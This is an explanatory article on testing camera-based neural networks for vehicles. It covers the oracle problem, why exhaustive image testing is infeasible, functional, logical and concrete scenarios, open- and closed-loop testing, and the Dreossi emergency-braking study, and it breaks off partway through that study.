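# Testing camera-based neural networks: why all inputs cannot be tried, and how scenario-based testing limits them to realistic ones

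## Camera-based networks, test inputs and requirements

A camera-based neural network is a program that takes an image as input and returns a label, such as "car ahead", or a command, such as a steering angle of three degrees to the left. Cars, drones and planetary rovers use such networks. A wrong output in traffic can kill someone, so engineers test the networks before releasing them. They cannot try every image a camera might deliver because there are far too many. One solution is scenario-based testing, in which testers describe the situations the machine will encounter, turn the descriptions into images, and check the network's outputs against a stated requirement.

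Scenario-based testing developed in the car industry. Makers of driver assistance systems used to demonstrate safety by driving long distances on test grounds and public roads. In *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018) argued that this would cost too much for more highly automated vehicles, and that testers should deliberately vary the operating situations instead. Most of the field's vocabulary comes from the car industry, but little of it is specific to cars.

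### Images and networks

A digital image is an array of numbers. The camera divides its view into a grid of *H* rows and *W* columns, and each cell, called a pixel, holds three numbers for the strength of red, green and blue light. In the usual format, each number is one of 256 whole numbers from 0 to 255. A black pixel is (0, 0, 0) and a pure red one is (255, 0, 0). An image with 1,080 rows and 1,920 columns therefore has 1,080 × 1,920 × 3 numbers, or about 6.2 million.

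The network is a function *f* from such arrays to outputs. Training sets its weights, the numbers by which it multiplies and adds up its inputs. Once engineers freeze the weights, the same array gives the same output every time. (Some networks take several successive images at once. The input is then longer, but the network is still a function.)

The form of the output depends on the task. A classifier that distinguishes *C* kinds of object returns *C* numbers, one for each kind, and its answer is the kind with the largest number. An object detector returns a table of candidate objects, sometimes thousands for one image, as *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) describes. A segmentation network assigns a class such as "road" or "person" to every pixel.

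*Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) compares two common ways to use a camera-based network in a vehicle. In one, the network only interprets the image, and separate software decides how to drive. In the other, the network turns the image directly into a driving command. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the second design from ALVINN, an early network that mapped road images to steering commands, through PilotNet, which learned to steer a real car from recordings of human drivers, to recent systems that often output a planned path instead of a steering angle.

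### What a test consists of

A test has an input, an expected output and a verdict. For example, a pocket calculator given 6 × 7 passes if it displays the expected output, 42. Industrial test specifications are longer. According to Menzel and colleagues, the car industry's functional safety standard, ISO 26262, calls for six items: an identifier, a reference to the thing under test, its configuration, the environmental conditions, the input data over time, and the expected behaviour "including acceptable variations". When the inputs are images, the expected behaviour is the hardest of these to specify.

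In software testing, an oracle is whatever supplies the expected output. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines the "test oracle problem" as the difficulty of telling correct from incorrect behaviour for a given input, and points out that without an automatic oracle a human has to judge. For a calculator, the oracle is arithmetic. Nobody has a formula that takes 6.2 million numbers and determines whether they show a pedestrian, and if one existed, engineers would use it instead of the network.

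So the expected output has to come from somewhere else. People can label the images by hand, which is slow, and they may disagree about a figure half hidden behind a parked van. For steering, testers can record what a human driver did: in the datasets that Ul Haq and colleagues use, each video frame carries the angle at which the driver held the wheel. But two good drivers will not hold it at exactly the same angle, so a small difference from the recording need not be a mistake. Testers therefore measure the size of the error over *n* images. If θᵢ is the recorded angle for image *i* and θ̂ᵢ the network's angle, the two usual measures are the mean absolute error and the root mean square error:

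$$\mathrm{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\theta_i - \hat\theta_i| \qquad \mathrm{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\theta_i - \hat\theta_i)^2}$$

The choice between MAE and RMSE matters because RMSE gives more weight to large errors. A network that is wrong by one degree on each of ten images has an MAE of 1 and an RMSE of 1. A network that is exactly right on nine images and wrong by ten degrees on the tenth also has an MAE of 1, but its RMSE is about 3.2.

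Simulators can provide a third oracle, because the software that draws a pedestrian also records where it drew one. In *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations*, Attaoui, Pastore and Briand (2024) use AirSim, a driving and drone simulator that produces a second picture with each image, in which the colour of each pixel encodes its correct class. *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth* (2025) deals with space simulators, which do not produce these maps, so the oracle problem remains.

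### Exhaustive testing in ordinary software

Exhaustive testing means running a system on every input it could receive and checking each output. Programmers had given up on it as a general method long before anyone tested a neural network. The classic argument is in Dijkstra's *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970). His university had bought a computer with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. Each factor can take 2²⁷ values, so there are 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, about 18 quadrillion. One multiplication took some tens of microseconds, so trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years.

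Dijkstra noted that the circuit would perform only a negligible fraction of those multiplications in its lifetime, yet it had to be right on all of them because nobody knew in advance which ones would be needed. Tests on a sample could miss whole classes of critical cases. He concluded that program testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show ...", and that anyone who wants more certainty has to look inside the mechanism and reason about its structure.

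The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes an exception to this remark, which is that testing every input does prove a program correct if it has finitely many inputs. Faster hardware has made this feasible for the multiplier, since 2⁵⁴ multiplications take about seven months at a billion a second. A camera can also deliver only finitely many images, but there are far too many to test even on faster machines.

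At a software engineering conference that NATO sponsored in Rome in 1969, the British computer scientist Tony Hoare spoke of the "ultimate futility" of exhaustive testing and had little more faith in sampling. He wanted proofs, with tests as their starting points. The American Alan Perlis answered that much of a program's complexity is spurious and that the real problem is "to isolate the right test cases". Scenario-based testing is closer to Perlis's view, since it depends on the choice of cases. For ordinary software, a programmer can read the code and write a test for each branch, but Attaoui and colleagues observe that inspecting a neural network's code does not reveal how it will behave. Testers therefore have to draw the cases from a description of the world in which the network will work.

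### Scenes, parameters and requirements

A *scene* is one arrangement of objects, light and weather at one moment, as the camera records it. A *scenario* is a sequence of scenes over time. Car industry standards use similar definitions, and *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2025) covers their history. However, some software tools use "scenario" for a whole distribution of scenes, and Attaoui and colleagues, who test networks on single pictures, treat the scene and the picture as the same thing. Distinguishing the scene from the picture is safer, because two photographs of the same street, taken a moment apart with nothing moving, will differ in thousands of pixels through sensor noise alone.

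A *scene parameter* is a quantity that people can interpret and that partly determines a scene, such as the distance to the car in front or the time of day. Ul Haq and colleagues use 32 scene parameters for their driving simulator, grouped under road, vehicle, weather and environment. They also use rules to exclude impossible or illegal combinations, such as speeds above 20 km/h on steep curved roads.

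The *operational design domain*, or ODD, is the set of conditions under which the maker intends the system to work. For a city shuttle, it might cover streets with a 50 km/h speed limit, by day and at dusk, without snow. A blizzard is possible but outside this ODD, so the maker does not claim that the shuttle can drive in one.

A *renderer* is software that turns scene parameters into an image. It may be a game engine, a simulator or a generative model (a network that produces images). Given parameters *s* and a renderer *R*, the network *f* receives the image *R*(*s*) and returns *f*(*R*(*s*)). The parameters never determine every detail of the image. A person or a software default must also set details such as the grain of the asphalt and the pattern of a coat.

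A *requirement* is a checkable statement of what the network or the whole system must do, with a threshold. "Keep a safe distance" is not yet a requirement because it has no threshold. Menzel and colleagues turn this example into a technical requirement by naming a distance in metres. In *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving*, Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2020) follow a draft standard in defining a test case as a scenario with pass and fail criteria. They also warn that a checkable requirement can still be wrong if it doesn't match what its writers wanted, leaves a safety goal uncovered, or contradicts another requirement.

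### Functional, logical and concrete scenarios

Scenarios must be written differently for different stages of a project. Experts discussing hazards want plain language, while running a test on a computer requires an exact value for every quantity. Menzel and colleagues concluded that no single notation could serve both purposes and proposed three levels of detail, which the field has widely adopted.

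A **functional scenario** describes a situation in words, such as *a car drives along a straight city street at dusk, and a pedestrian steps off the kerb and crosses in front of it*. Experts can discuss what might go wrong in it, but no machine can run it.

A **logical scenario** replaces the words with parameters and gives each a range. "At dusk" becomes a range for the height of the sun, and "in front of it" becomes a range of distances. A **concrete scenario** picks one value from each range. With invented but plausible numbers, the example looks like this:

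| Scene parameter | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the car | 20 to 50 km/h | 40 km/h |
| Distance to the pedestrian on leaving the kerb | 10 to 60 m | 20 m |
| Walking speed | 0.8 to 2.0 m/s | 1.4 m/s |
| Position of the sun | 0° to 6° below the horizon | 4° below |
| Light that the clothing reflects | 5 to 60% | 10% |
| Street lamps | on or off | on |

At 40 km/h the car would cover the 20 metres in 1.8 seconds if it did not brake. By then the pedestrian would be 2.5 metres from the kerb and, in a lane of ordinary width, in the car's path.

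A logical scenario can also contain conditions that link the parameters. One condition might require the lamps to be on whenever the sun is more than 3° below the horizon, and another might exclude cases in which no car could stop in time. Suppose the car needs half a second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². Its stopping distance at speed *v*, in metres per second, is *v*/2 + *v*²/12, or about 16 metres at 40 km/h and 23 metres at 50 km/h. The scenario would then exclude a pedestrian who steps out 15 metres ahead of a car at 50 km/h. Excluding such cases is debatable, because it is also useful to know whether the car at least brakes, but a tester who keeps them needs a different requirement for them.

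If the *n* parameters have ranges *V*₁ to *V*ₙ, the logical scenario is the set *V*₁ × … × *V*ₙ without the points that violate a condition. A concrete scenario is one point of that set. A continuous range holds infinitely many values, so even for this one street crossing, the tester must choose which concrete scenarios to test. The ranges may have probabilities, for instance to record how often people walk at each speed.

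Practice has since departed somewhat from the original scheme. According to Neurohr and colleagues, practitioners made little use of conditions between parameters, and the industry's standard format for logical scenarios left them out. Another level, the abstract scenario, has been added between the functional and the logical. It uses formal logic to state relations such as "the pedestrian crosses in front of the car", and several scenario languages work this way. Neurohr and colleagues also noted that the 2018 definition does not specify whether a concrete scenario fixes only the starting conditions or every scene that follows. The table above fixes only the starting conditions, so what happens next depends on what the car does.

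### Testing the network and testing the vehicle

In a network-level test, the images are fixed before the test begins, so the network's output does not affect them. For example, a recording of the dusk scenario in which the car does not brake lasts 1.8 seconds and contains 54 images at 30 frames a second. The tester runs the network on each image and compares the output with the pedestrian's true position. The network might be required to detect the pedestrian in at least 80% of the images.

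In a system-level test the network sits inside a vehicle, real or simulated, and its output has consequences. It detects the pedestrian, the car brakes, and the next image shows the street from a point less far along than it would otherwise have been. If *sₜ* is the scene at step *t* and *g* stands for the car's software and the laws of motion, then

$$s_{t+1} = g(s_t,\, f(R(s_t)))$$

and every output helps to determine the next input. The requirement now concerns the vehicle, for instance that it must stop at least one metre short of the line on which the pedestrian is walking.

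The same network can pass one kind of test and fail the other. Suppose it misses the pedestrian in 10 of the 54 images. Its detection rate is 81%, so it passes the first test. If the misses are scattered and the driving software keeps a detected pedestrian in memory for a few frames, the car stops about four metres short of the pedestrian and also passes the second test. If the misses are in the first ten images, the car travels another 3.7 metres before it reacts, stops only about half a metre short, and fails.

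Ul Haq and colleagues call the two modes offline and online testing, and others call them open-loop and closed-loop testing. These terms cover two distinctions, what is under test and whether the outputs feed back into the inputs. The two usually go together, but *AD$^2$* (2026) describes a mixed case, in which the tester runs a complete driving system on recorded data. In *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025), practitioners report using open-loop tests mainly for single components and closed-loop tests for the behaviour of the whole system. They run the closed-loop tests mostly in simulation because physical trials are expensive.

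Tests on fixed images miss anything that builds up over time. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists accumulating errors, interaction with other road users and the ability to recover from a mistake among the things they miss. A steering network that pulls slightly to the left has a small error on every recorded image. In a moving car, the same fault takes the vehicle steadily towards the centre line, until the camera records views that are rare in recordings of competent drivers. The network may perform even worse on those views. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) calls this the snowball effect and suggests it as a possible explanation for cases where tests on fixed images disagree with tests in which the network controls the car.

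With the loop closed, the tester no longer fully controls what the test contains. Suppose a script sends the pedestrian off the kerb six seconds into the run. A cautious car that has already slowed down for the poor light may then be 50 metres away instead of 20, so it stops easily and passes a much milder test than the tester designed. *Scenario Orchestration for Closed-loop Policy Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls this closed-loop drift and proposes adjusting the other road users' behaviour during the test so that the intended encounter still takes place.

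## How many images a camera can produce, and why they cannot all be tested

### The count

A single pixel that can only be black or white allows two images. A second such pixel doubles the number to four, and a third doubles it again. In general, every extra value in the array multiplies the count by the number of levels that value can take. An image with *W* columns, *H* rows and *C* channels (one for grey, three for colour), in which each value has *L* levels, therefore has

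$$N = L^{\,W \times H \times C}$$

possible versions. Together they form the *image space*. The formula counts arrays of numbers, whether or not they look like anything.

*Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) gives the example of an automatic braking system whose input is a colour image of 1000 × 600 pixels. The image has 1.8 million values with 256 levels each, so there are $256^{1{,}800{,}000}$ possible images. Since $\log_{10} 256$ is about 2.40824, this is roughly $10^{4{,}334{,}832}$. Written out at 3,000 digits a page, the number would fill more than 1,400 pages.

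| Input | Values | Possible versions |
|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 pixels, black or white | 64 | $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ |
| 2 × 2 pixels, colour | 12 | $7.9 \times 10^{28}$ |
| 28 × 28 pixels, grey | 784 | about $10^{1{,}888}$ |
| 1000 × 600 pixels, colour | 1,800,000 | about $10^{4{,}334{,}832}$ |
| 1920 × 1080 pixels, colour | 6,220,800 | about $10^{14{,}981{,}179}$ |
| One second of 1000 × 600 colour video, 30 frames | 54,000,000 | about $10^{130{,}044{,}958}$ |

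Published figures can look much smaller than these. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, put the number of 1200 × 1200 colour images above $10^{6{,}000{,}000}$. This lower bound is correct but loose, because they round down both the number of pixels and the number of levels to simplify the calculation. Without rounding, the exponent is about 10.4 million.

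A machine that tested a trillion images a second, far faster than any network runs, would finish the 8 × 8 black-and-white images in 213 days and the four-pixel colour images in 2.5 billion years. If it had been testing the 1000 × 600 images since the Big Bang, it would have done about 4 × 10²⁹ of them, but their total number is 10 raised to a power of more than four million. Putting one such machine on every atom in the observable universe, of which there are about 10⁸⁰, would add only 80 to the exponent of the number tested. Making each machine a billion times faster would add nine more, which would help no more than dropping four of the 1.8 million values from each image.

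Using fewer colours does not make it possible to test every image either. With only two levels for each colour value, the 1000 × 600 image still has about $10^{541{,}854}$ versions. A network that takes several successive video frames as its input has even more possible inputs. Each frame can be any image regardless of the others, so the exponent is multiplied by the number of frames.

Even the variants of one photograph that look identical to it are too many to test. If each value may stay as it is, rise by one level or fall by one level, there are $3^{1{,}800{,}000}$ variants, or about $10^{858{,}818}$ (slightly fewer if some values are already at 0 or 255 and can move only one way).

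Changing a single pixel of an image to any other colour gives about 10¹³ variants. The imaginary machine could test them all in ten seconds, but a more ordinary one, testing a thousand images a second, would need about 320 years. Changing two pixels gives 5 × 10²⁵ variants, which would take even the imaginary machine 1.6 million years.

### Counting only the pictures that show something

Hardly any of these arrays could come from a lens pointed at a real scene. In *The Number of All Possible Meaningful or Discernible Pictures*, Pavlidis (2009) first counts the possible images of 32 × 32 pixels with one bit per colour, of which there are $2^{3072}$. (He equates this with about 10³⁰⁰. It is about 10⁹²⁵, but nothing later depends on the figure.) He then asks how many pictures an observer would accept as something a camera could have captured.

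He builds a family of acceptable pictures and counts them. He divides an image of 540 × 540 pixels into a 9 × 9 grid. Each of the 81 blocks is either empty or holds one of four sea creatures, so there are 5⁸¹ pictures, more than 10⁵⁶. A 20 × 20 grid on a 1200 × 1200 image, with ten choices for each block, gives 10⁴⁰⁰ pictures. Both numbers are lower bounds, because many realistic pictures are not grids of sea creatures.

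These estimates also vary widely with their assumptions. In an earlier draft, Pavlidis counted possible images of birds in a bright sky. A 10 × 10 grid in which each block had a bird or no bird gave 10³⁰ images, and a finer grid with a hundred choices for each block gave 10⁸⁰⁰. The exponent depends on how many blocks and creatures he allows, and on his assumption that any combination of blocks still counts as a scene. No comparable argument gives an upper bound.

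Pavlidis also asks how many pictures people can tell apart. He wrote a program that shows two grids side by side, identical except for one block, and found that people could spot the difference on a 6 × 6 grid within a few seconds. With five choices for each block, there are 5³⁶ discernible pictures, or more than 10²⁵, and the trillion-a-second machine would need about 460,000 years to go through them. The earlier draft allowed only two choices, which gives 2³⁶ pictures, or about 69 billion. The same machine would finish those in less than a tenth of a second, so the smallest of these bounds does not show that testing is infeasible, but the others do.

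Pavlidis's paper also gives a much higher figure, 10⁵⁴⁰⁰, which he attributes to the parameters in a 1987 paper by the vision researcher John Tsotsos, while noting that counting images was not that paper's focus. In *Complexity Level Analysis Revisited*, Tsotsos (2017) describes the 1987 work as an analysis of how much computation it takes to find one pattern inside an image. The large number in that analysis, $2^P$, is the number of subsets of pixels that a search might have to examine within a single image of *P* pixels. So 10⁵⁴⁰⁰ is not his estimate of how many pictures people can distinguish. In their 2024 paper, Tsotsos and Goldman used Pavlidis's 10⁴⁰⁰ as a lower bound on the number of images a camera could capture.

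### Why random samples do not help

When there are too many inputs to try, a tester would normally run a sample. The simplest way to sample images is to draw every value at random, but this produces static. Such an image is very unlikely to have even a small patch of uniform blue sky, ten pixels by ten, in a given place. If "uniform" means that each of the patch's 300 values falls within a particular band of 32 levels, each value has a one-in-eight chance of doing so, and the chance for all 300 is (1/8)³⁰⁰, or about one in 10²⁷¹. Allowing the patch to be anywhere in the image and to have any colour improves the odds by a factor of only about 10¹³.

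The same thing happens with small images. *SINVAD* (2020), which presents a method for generating test images, notes that most random 28 × 28 grey images look like static rather than digits. Calude and Lewis, who studied programs that generate patterns, note that most possible images are random and that people could not tell them apart. Testing a network on a random sample therefore measures how it treats static. If the network's only labels are "car", "pedestrian" and "cyclist", static has no correct label to compare with the network's output.

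The alternative is to sample only realistic images. Goldman and Tsotsos accept that this would work if the sample were random. But drawing a random sample normally requires a list of the population or a process that generates it, and nobody has a list of all realistic street scenes. One exception is a hospital that collects every X-ray it takes in a year. If its X-rays change little from year to year, the collection can serve as a random sample for that hospital. Most image collections are not random samples, because search engines and photographers select the images.

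Size does not cure this. Let *N* be the number of images in the population and *n* the number in the sample. Goldman and Tsotsos use a formula from survey statistics for the expected squared error of the measured accuracy:

$$\mathrm{MSE} = E[\rho^2] \times \frac{N-1}{n} \times \left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right) \times \sigma^2$$

Here σ² is the variance of the network's correctness over the population, at most 1/4, and ρ is the correlation between whether an image is in the sample and whether the network is right about it. In a random sample, ρ² averages 1/(*N* − 1), so the population size *N* nearly cancels out and the error shrinks as the sample grows. If the collectors favour easy images even slightly, *N* stays in the formula. With a population of 10²⁰ images and a sample of a billion, a correlation of one in a million is enough for a typical error of about 16 percentage points.

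We don't know how large ρ is for real collections, and Goldman and Tsotsos stress that it cannot be determined from the sample itself. Their most pessimistic result is that the error bound doesn't improve at all with more images. This is a worst case over every possible way of collecting the images, so it does not show that actual test sets are that bad.

Even a properly random sample of photographs would seldom contain unusual ones. *DeepXplore* (2017), which presents a testing tool for neural networks, gives the example of a network that labels an image as a car whenever it contains both a nose and the colour red. A test set would need something like a picture of a clown to reveal this fault.

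### Searching the image space for failures

A directed search finds failures much faster than random drawing does, but most of the image space is not worth searching for useful ones. In the best-known demonstration, carried out in 2014 and published as *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015) tried to make images that no person could recognise but that a network would label with high confidence. They used a version of LeNet that reads handwritten digits and made errors on 0.94% of its test images, and a version of AlexNet trained on 1.3 million photographs in a thousand categories.

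Their search imitated evolution. It kept one image for each category, altered images at random, and replaced a category's image whenever an altered one scored higher. Some runs changed pixel values directly. Others changed a small formula that computed the colour of each pixel from its position, and so tended to produce regular patterns.

The direct method took fewer than 50 rounds to produce, for each of the ten digits, an image of static that the digit network labelled as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence. The photograph network was more resistant to static, with a median confidence of about 22% across its thousand categories after 20,000 rounds, although images for 45 categories had reached 99%. Patterned images reached a median of 88% after 5,000 rounds, similar to the network's confidence on natural photographs. The image for "baseball" had red stitching on a white background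 and no ball. People could often see why a label fitted once they knew it, but would not have guessed it.

Nguyen and colleagues then tried to fix the digit network. They added a category for fooling images, put the images they had found into it, and retrained. The retrained network recognised those images, but a new search found others that it mislabelled, and this still happened after many rounds of retraining.

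These networks are old and the percentages may not hold for current ones, but the difficulty for testers does not depend on them. A search over pixels can keep returning arrays that no camera will produce, and correcting the network's response to them may not make it better at recognising a pedestrian. Testers also cannot write a simple filter to discard these arrays. *SINVAD* observes that images which satisfy a test generator's criterion are often not meaningful. *Manifold-based Test Generation for Image Classifiers* (2020) used two kinds of search to steer generated images of digits and clothing towards realism, but still had people judge which ones were valid, because no logical specification separates real data from the rest.

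### Similar images, different outputs

Testers of ordinary software can also reduce the number of inputs by dividing them into *equivalence classes*, groups that the program should treat alike, and trying one or two members of each. If a program charges one rate for letters up to 20 grams, a correct price for a 12-gram letter is good evidence that the price for a 13-gram letter is correct too, because a single comparison with 20 grams handles both. Equivalence classes would also make Pavlidis's large numbers manageable, since two pictures that differ by one fish would need only one test if the network were guaranteed to give the same answer for both.

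A network has no such line of code. All images go through the same long calculation, and nothing in it separates "photographs of sofas" from other images. *Testing Deep Learning Models* (Ahuja, Gotlieb and Spieker, 2022) shows a photograph of a white shark that a publicly distributed network labels correctly. When the picture is flipped left to right, the same network labels it "washbasin". Nguyen and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a change too small to see switched the label of a lion image to "library".

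Yuille and Liu (2018), in *Deep Nets*, describe a more systematic test, in which researchers placed a sofa in a simulated room, moved the camera around it, and measured how well a detection network found it from each position. They used average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed objects and false alarms. From 30 degrees above the horizontal, the network scored 1.0 at two of the camera angles. From 60 degrees above, it scored between 0.1 and 0.65. Yuille and Liu suggest that the training photographs favoured certain viewpoints. A tester who treated "this sofa in this room" as one class could have picked a camera position where the network scored 1.0 and concluded that it finds the sofa.

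Newer networks may get the shark and the sofa right, but testers still cannot group images safely unless they know which differences the network ignores, which is partly what they are testing to find out.

### A limit on robustness over all images

Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, proved that no classifier, whether or not it is a neural network, can keep its labels unchanged under small alterations across the whole image space. A test on one image therefore cannot always stand for all the images near it.

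They call a class of images *interesting* if it contains at least one image and at most half of all images. (A class with more than half must contain a great deal of static.) Take images of *n* × *n* pixels with *h* channels and choose any number *c* greater than zero. Within an interesting class, consider the images that keep their label under every possible change to as many as

$$2 + c\,n\sqrt{h}$$

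of their values. Dai and Gifford's theorem is that these images make up less than $2e^{-2c^2}$ of the class.

The proof treats images as points and joins two points whenever the images differ in exactly one value. In such a network, a set that holds no more than half of the points has nearly all of its members close to its edge. The proof relies on a known theorem that gives a minimum for how fast a set grows when one repeatedly adds all its neighbours. If many images in a class were far from its edge, adding their neighbours step by step would produce a set larger than the class while still inside it, which is impossible.

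The 1000 × 600 colour image has 1.8 million values, so $n\sqrt{h}$ becomes the square root of 1.8 million, about 1,342. The image need not be square, because the argument depends only on the number of values. With *c* = 1.63, the robust share is below 1%, so for more than 99% of the images in any interesting class, some change to about 2,200 values, or one in 800, alters the label.

Such a change can be visible, since each altered value may go all the way from dark to bright. Dai and Gifford illustrate this by drawing the outline of a parachute over a photograph. The outline alters few values but adds a new object to the picture, so a good classifier may be right to change its answer. They argue that the theorem also applies to people, provided they would decline to label at least half of all images.

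A classifier can satisfy the theorem and still be robust on realistic images, because the theorem gives every array in a class the same weight, and realistic pictures are so rare that all of them could belong to the exempt 1%. For example, a simple classifier that Dai and Gifford use elsewhere in their paper scales each value to lie between 0 and 1, adds them all up, and chooses between two labels depending on whether the total is below half the maximum. For the 1000 × 600 image, the dividing line is 900,000. A random image typically has a total within about 400 of that line, so changing a few hundred values can flip its label. A dusk photograph with an average brightness of 40% has a total of 720,000. Flipping its label means adding 180,000, and since no value can rise by more than 1, at least 180,000 values have to change. The classifier is therefore fragile on almost all possible images,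 even though it is very stable on the photograph. Dai and Gifford mention earlier work that bounds robustness on natural images, but those bounds depend on an assumed function for generating the images.

The brightness classifier also shows that a proof can cover a set of images too large to test. The dusk photograph has $10^{858{,}818}$ variants in which each value changes by at most one level. One level is 1/255 of the scale, so the total can rise by at most 1,800,000/255, or about 7,059, far less than the 180,000 needed to change the label. Every variant therefore gets the same label, so none needs to be tested. Such proofs are much harder for a trained network than for a sum, and Goldman and Tsotsos note that proving something about all the images a network will receive first requires specifying which images those are.

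## The argument for testing only scenes expected in deployment

Testers usually specify the images a network will receive by describing the scenes behind them. The argument for testing on such scenes, and leaving out the rest of the image space, runs as follows:

1. A network can do harm only through images that it receives in use.
2. Those images are a minute part of the image space.
3. Scene parameters can describe them.
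4. Testers should therefore pick values for the parameters, render the images, and run the network on those.

The claim about harm is hard to dispute. If a network labels a pattern of static as a pedestrian but no camera ever delivers that pattern, no car will brake for it. But an error can cause harm on any image a camera does deliver, including one taken through a cracked lens or one of a road sign that someone has painted over. Errors on unrealistic images can also be useful to engineers. Houben, Abrecht and colleagues (2021) note in *Inspect, Understand, Overcome*, a survey of safety methods for neural networks, that training on images altered to cause errors can make a network more robust, even if those images would never occur in deployment.

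Formal verification checks mathematically whether a system meets a requirement. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, write that engineers normally play safe by including some impossible behaviour in the model of the system's surroundings. This is usually acceptable for a device driver (the software that operates a printer or a disk), but for a car in rush-hour traffic they expect it to produce so many false bug reports that the results would be useless.

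### How rare realistic images are

Only a tiny fraction of pixel arrays resemble photographs, as *Recomposed realities* (2025) notes, mainly because neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values. *Lossless Image Compression Using Multi-level Dictionaries* (2024) explains that when images are reduced to black and white, neighbouring pixels take the same value except at edges and other sharp changes. Natural images reduced in this way therefore contain only a tiny fraction of the 2⁶⁴ possible black-and-white patches of 8 × 8 pixels.

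That count alone is weak evidence, because a million images of static would also show only a tiny fraction of the possible patches. Any million one-megapixel images contain at most about a trillion such patches, less than one in ten million of those possible. Unlike static, which hardly ever repeats a patch, a clear sky repeats the same one thousands of times.

*Towards an Understanding of Neural Networks in Natural-Image Spaces* (2018) argues that realistic images make up an even smaller share of all possible images as resolution rises, because their number grows more slowly than the total. Doubling the rows and columns of pixels quadruples the exponent in the total but doesn't change the scene in front of the camera.

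But there are still too many realistic images to test, since Pavlidis's lower bound on their number is 10⁴⁰⁰. A billion cameras, each recording 30 images a second for a century, would capture only about 10²⁰ of them, but nobody knows in advance which ones. Testers therefore need a compact description of realistic images to choose tests from.

Many researchers think that real data lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it, an idea called the *manifold hypothesis*. The Earth's surface is an example of a manifold. It lies in three-dimensional space, but latitude and longitude are enough to specify a place on it. *Quantifying Visual Image Quality* (2021) suggests that typical natural images may form such a surface, which would reduce the number of samples that experiments need. *Towards an Understanding of Neural Networks in Natural-Image Spaces* proposes instead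 that there are many separate surfaces, one for each family of images that harmless edits can turn into one another.

Byun and Rayadurgam (2020), in *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance*, used the idea to generate tests. They trained a generative model on handwritten digits to turn a requested digit and 32 numbers into a picture. They then chose the numbers at random and gave the pictures to a classifier with 99.15% validation accuracy. It took about six minutes and 300,256 pictures to find 1,000 apparent errors. They inspected these by hand in 28 minutes and judged 663 valid. In the rest, either the picture confused people too or the generator had drawn the wrong digit.

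This is a much better yield of meaningful failures than a search over pixels gives. However, the classifier's apparent error rate was only 0.33% on the generated digits, compared with 0.85% on the validation images, so the random draws were probably easier than real handwriting. The 32 numbers also have no guaranteed meaning, so a tester cannot use such a model to generate "dusk, 40 metres" unless one of its numbers happens to encode the distance. Scene parameters that people choose have a meaning, but people may leave out something important.

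### The emergency-braking study

In 2017, Dreossi and colleagues worked through a full example using the automatic braking system whose 1000 × 600 images appeared above. They placed a single car on a picture of a two-lane desert road and replaced the 1.8 million values of each image with three parameters: the car's position from left to right, its distance from the camera, and the brightness of the picture.

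Each parameter runs from 0 to 1, so the possible values of (*x*, *z*, *b*) form a cube. The function γ, which the paper calls the concretization function, acts as a renderer and turns each point of the cube into one picture, γ(*x*, *z*, *b*). At (0, 0, 0) the car is on the left, close to the camera and in poor light, and at (1, 1, 1) it is on the right, far away and in bright light.

Dreossi and colleagues tested AlexNet and Inception-v3, two general-purpose image classifiers that were trained on the photograph collection ImageNet, not made for driving, and are now of historical interest. They used 1,000 points from a *lattice sequence*, which covers the cube more evenly than random points because random points leave clumps and gaps. The *i*-th of *m* points has coordinates *i*/*m* and the fractional parts of *i*α₁ and *i*α₂, where α₁ and α₂ are irrational numbers.

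Inception-v3 found the car in more of the pictures than AlexNet did. AlexNet tended to find the car in either lane but miss it in the middle of the road, perhaps because its training photographs included too few cars there. Inception-v3 made an isolated error at (0.1933, 0.0244, 0.4589), in a region where it otherwise found the car.

Dreossi and colleagues interpolated from the 1,000 results to build a map of the cube for each network, which predicted whether the network would find the car at points they had not tried. On 300 randomly chosen pictures, the map's predictions were wrong 8.67% of the time for AlexNet and 17.33% of the time for Inception-v3. Inception-v3 was the better network but had the less accurate map, so a low error rate does not make a network's remaining errors easy to predict.

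### Which errors can cause a collision

A network's error is dangerous only if it causes the vehicle to do something dangerous. Dreossi and colleagues therefore further restricted the tests to scenes in which an error could break a requirement on the whole vehicle. Seshia and colleagues expect such a requirement to be easier to write than one for the network, because a requirement like "keep a minimum distance from every object" does not refer to images.

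In the simulation, a car approaches a stationary one, and the distance between them must never fall to zero. The starting speed is between 0 and 40 mph and the starting distance between 0 and 60 metres. Radar measures the distance to anything within 30 metres. Beyond that, the system relies on the camera and the classifier, and enters a warning mode when they report an obstacle. If the driver then fails to brake, the system brakes by itself.

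Dreossi and colleagues first replaced the real classifier with a perfect one and recorded the starting conditions *U*⁺ from which the car avoided a collision. They then did the same with a classifier that was always wrong, which gave a set *U*⁻. The starting conditions fall into three groups:

- In *U*⁻, the car avoids a collision even with the always-wrong classifier, so errors do no harm.
- Outside *U*⁺, the car crashes even with the perfect classifier, so a better network would not help.
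- In *U*⁺ but not in *U*⁻, the outcome depends on the classifier. The paper calls this the *region of uncertainty*.

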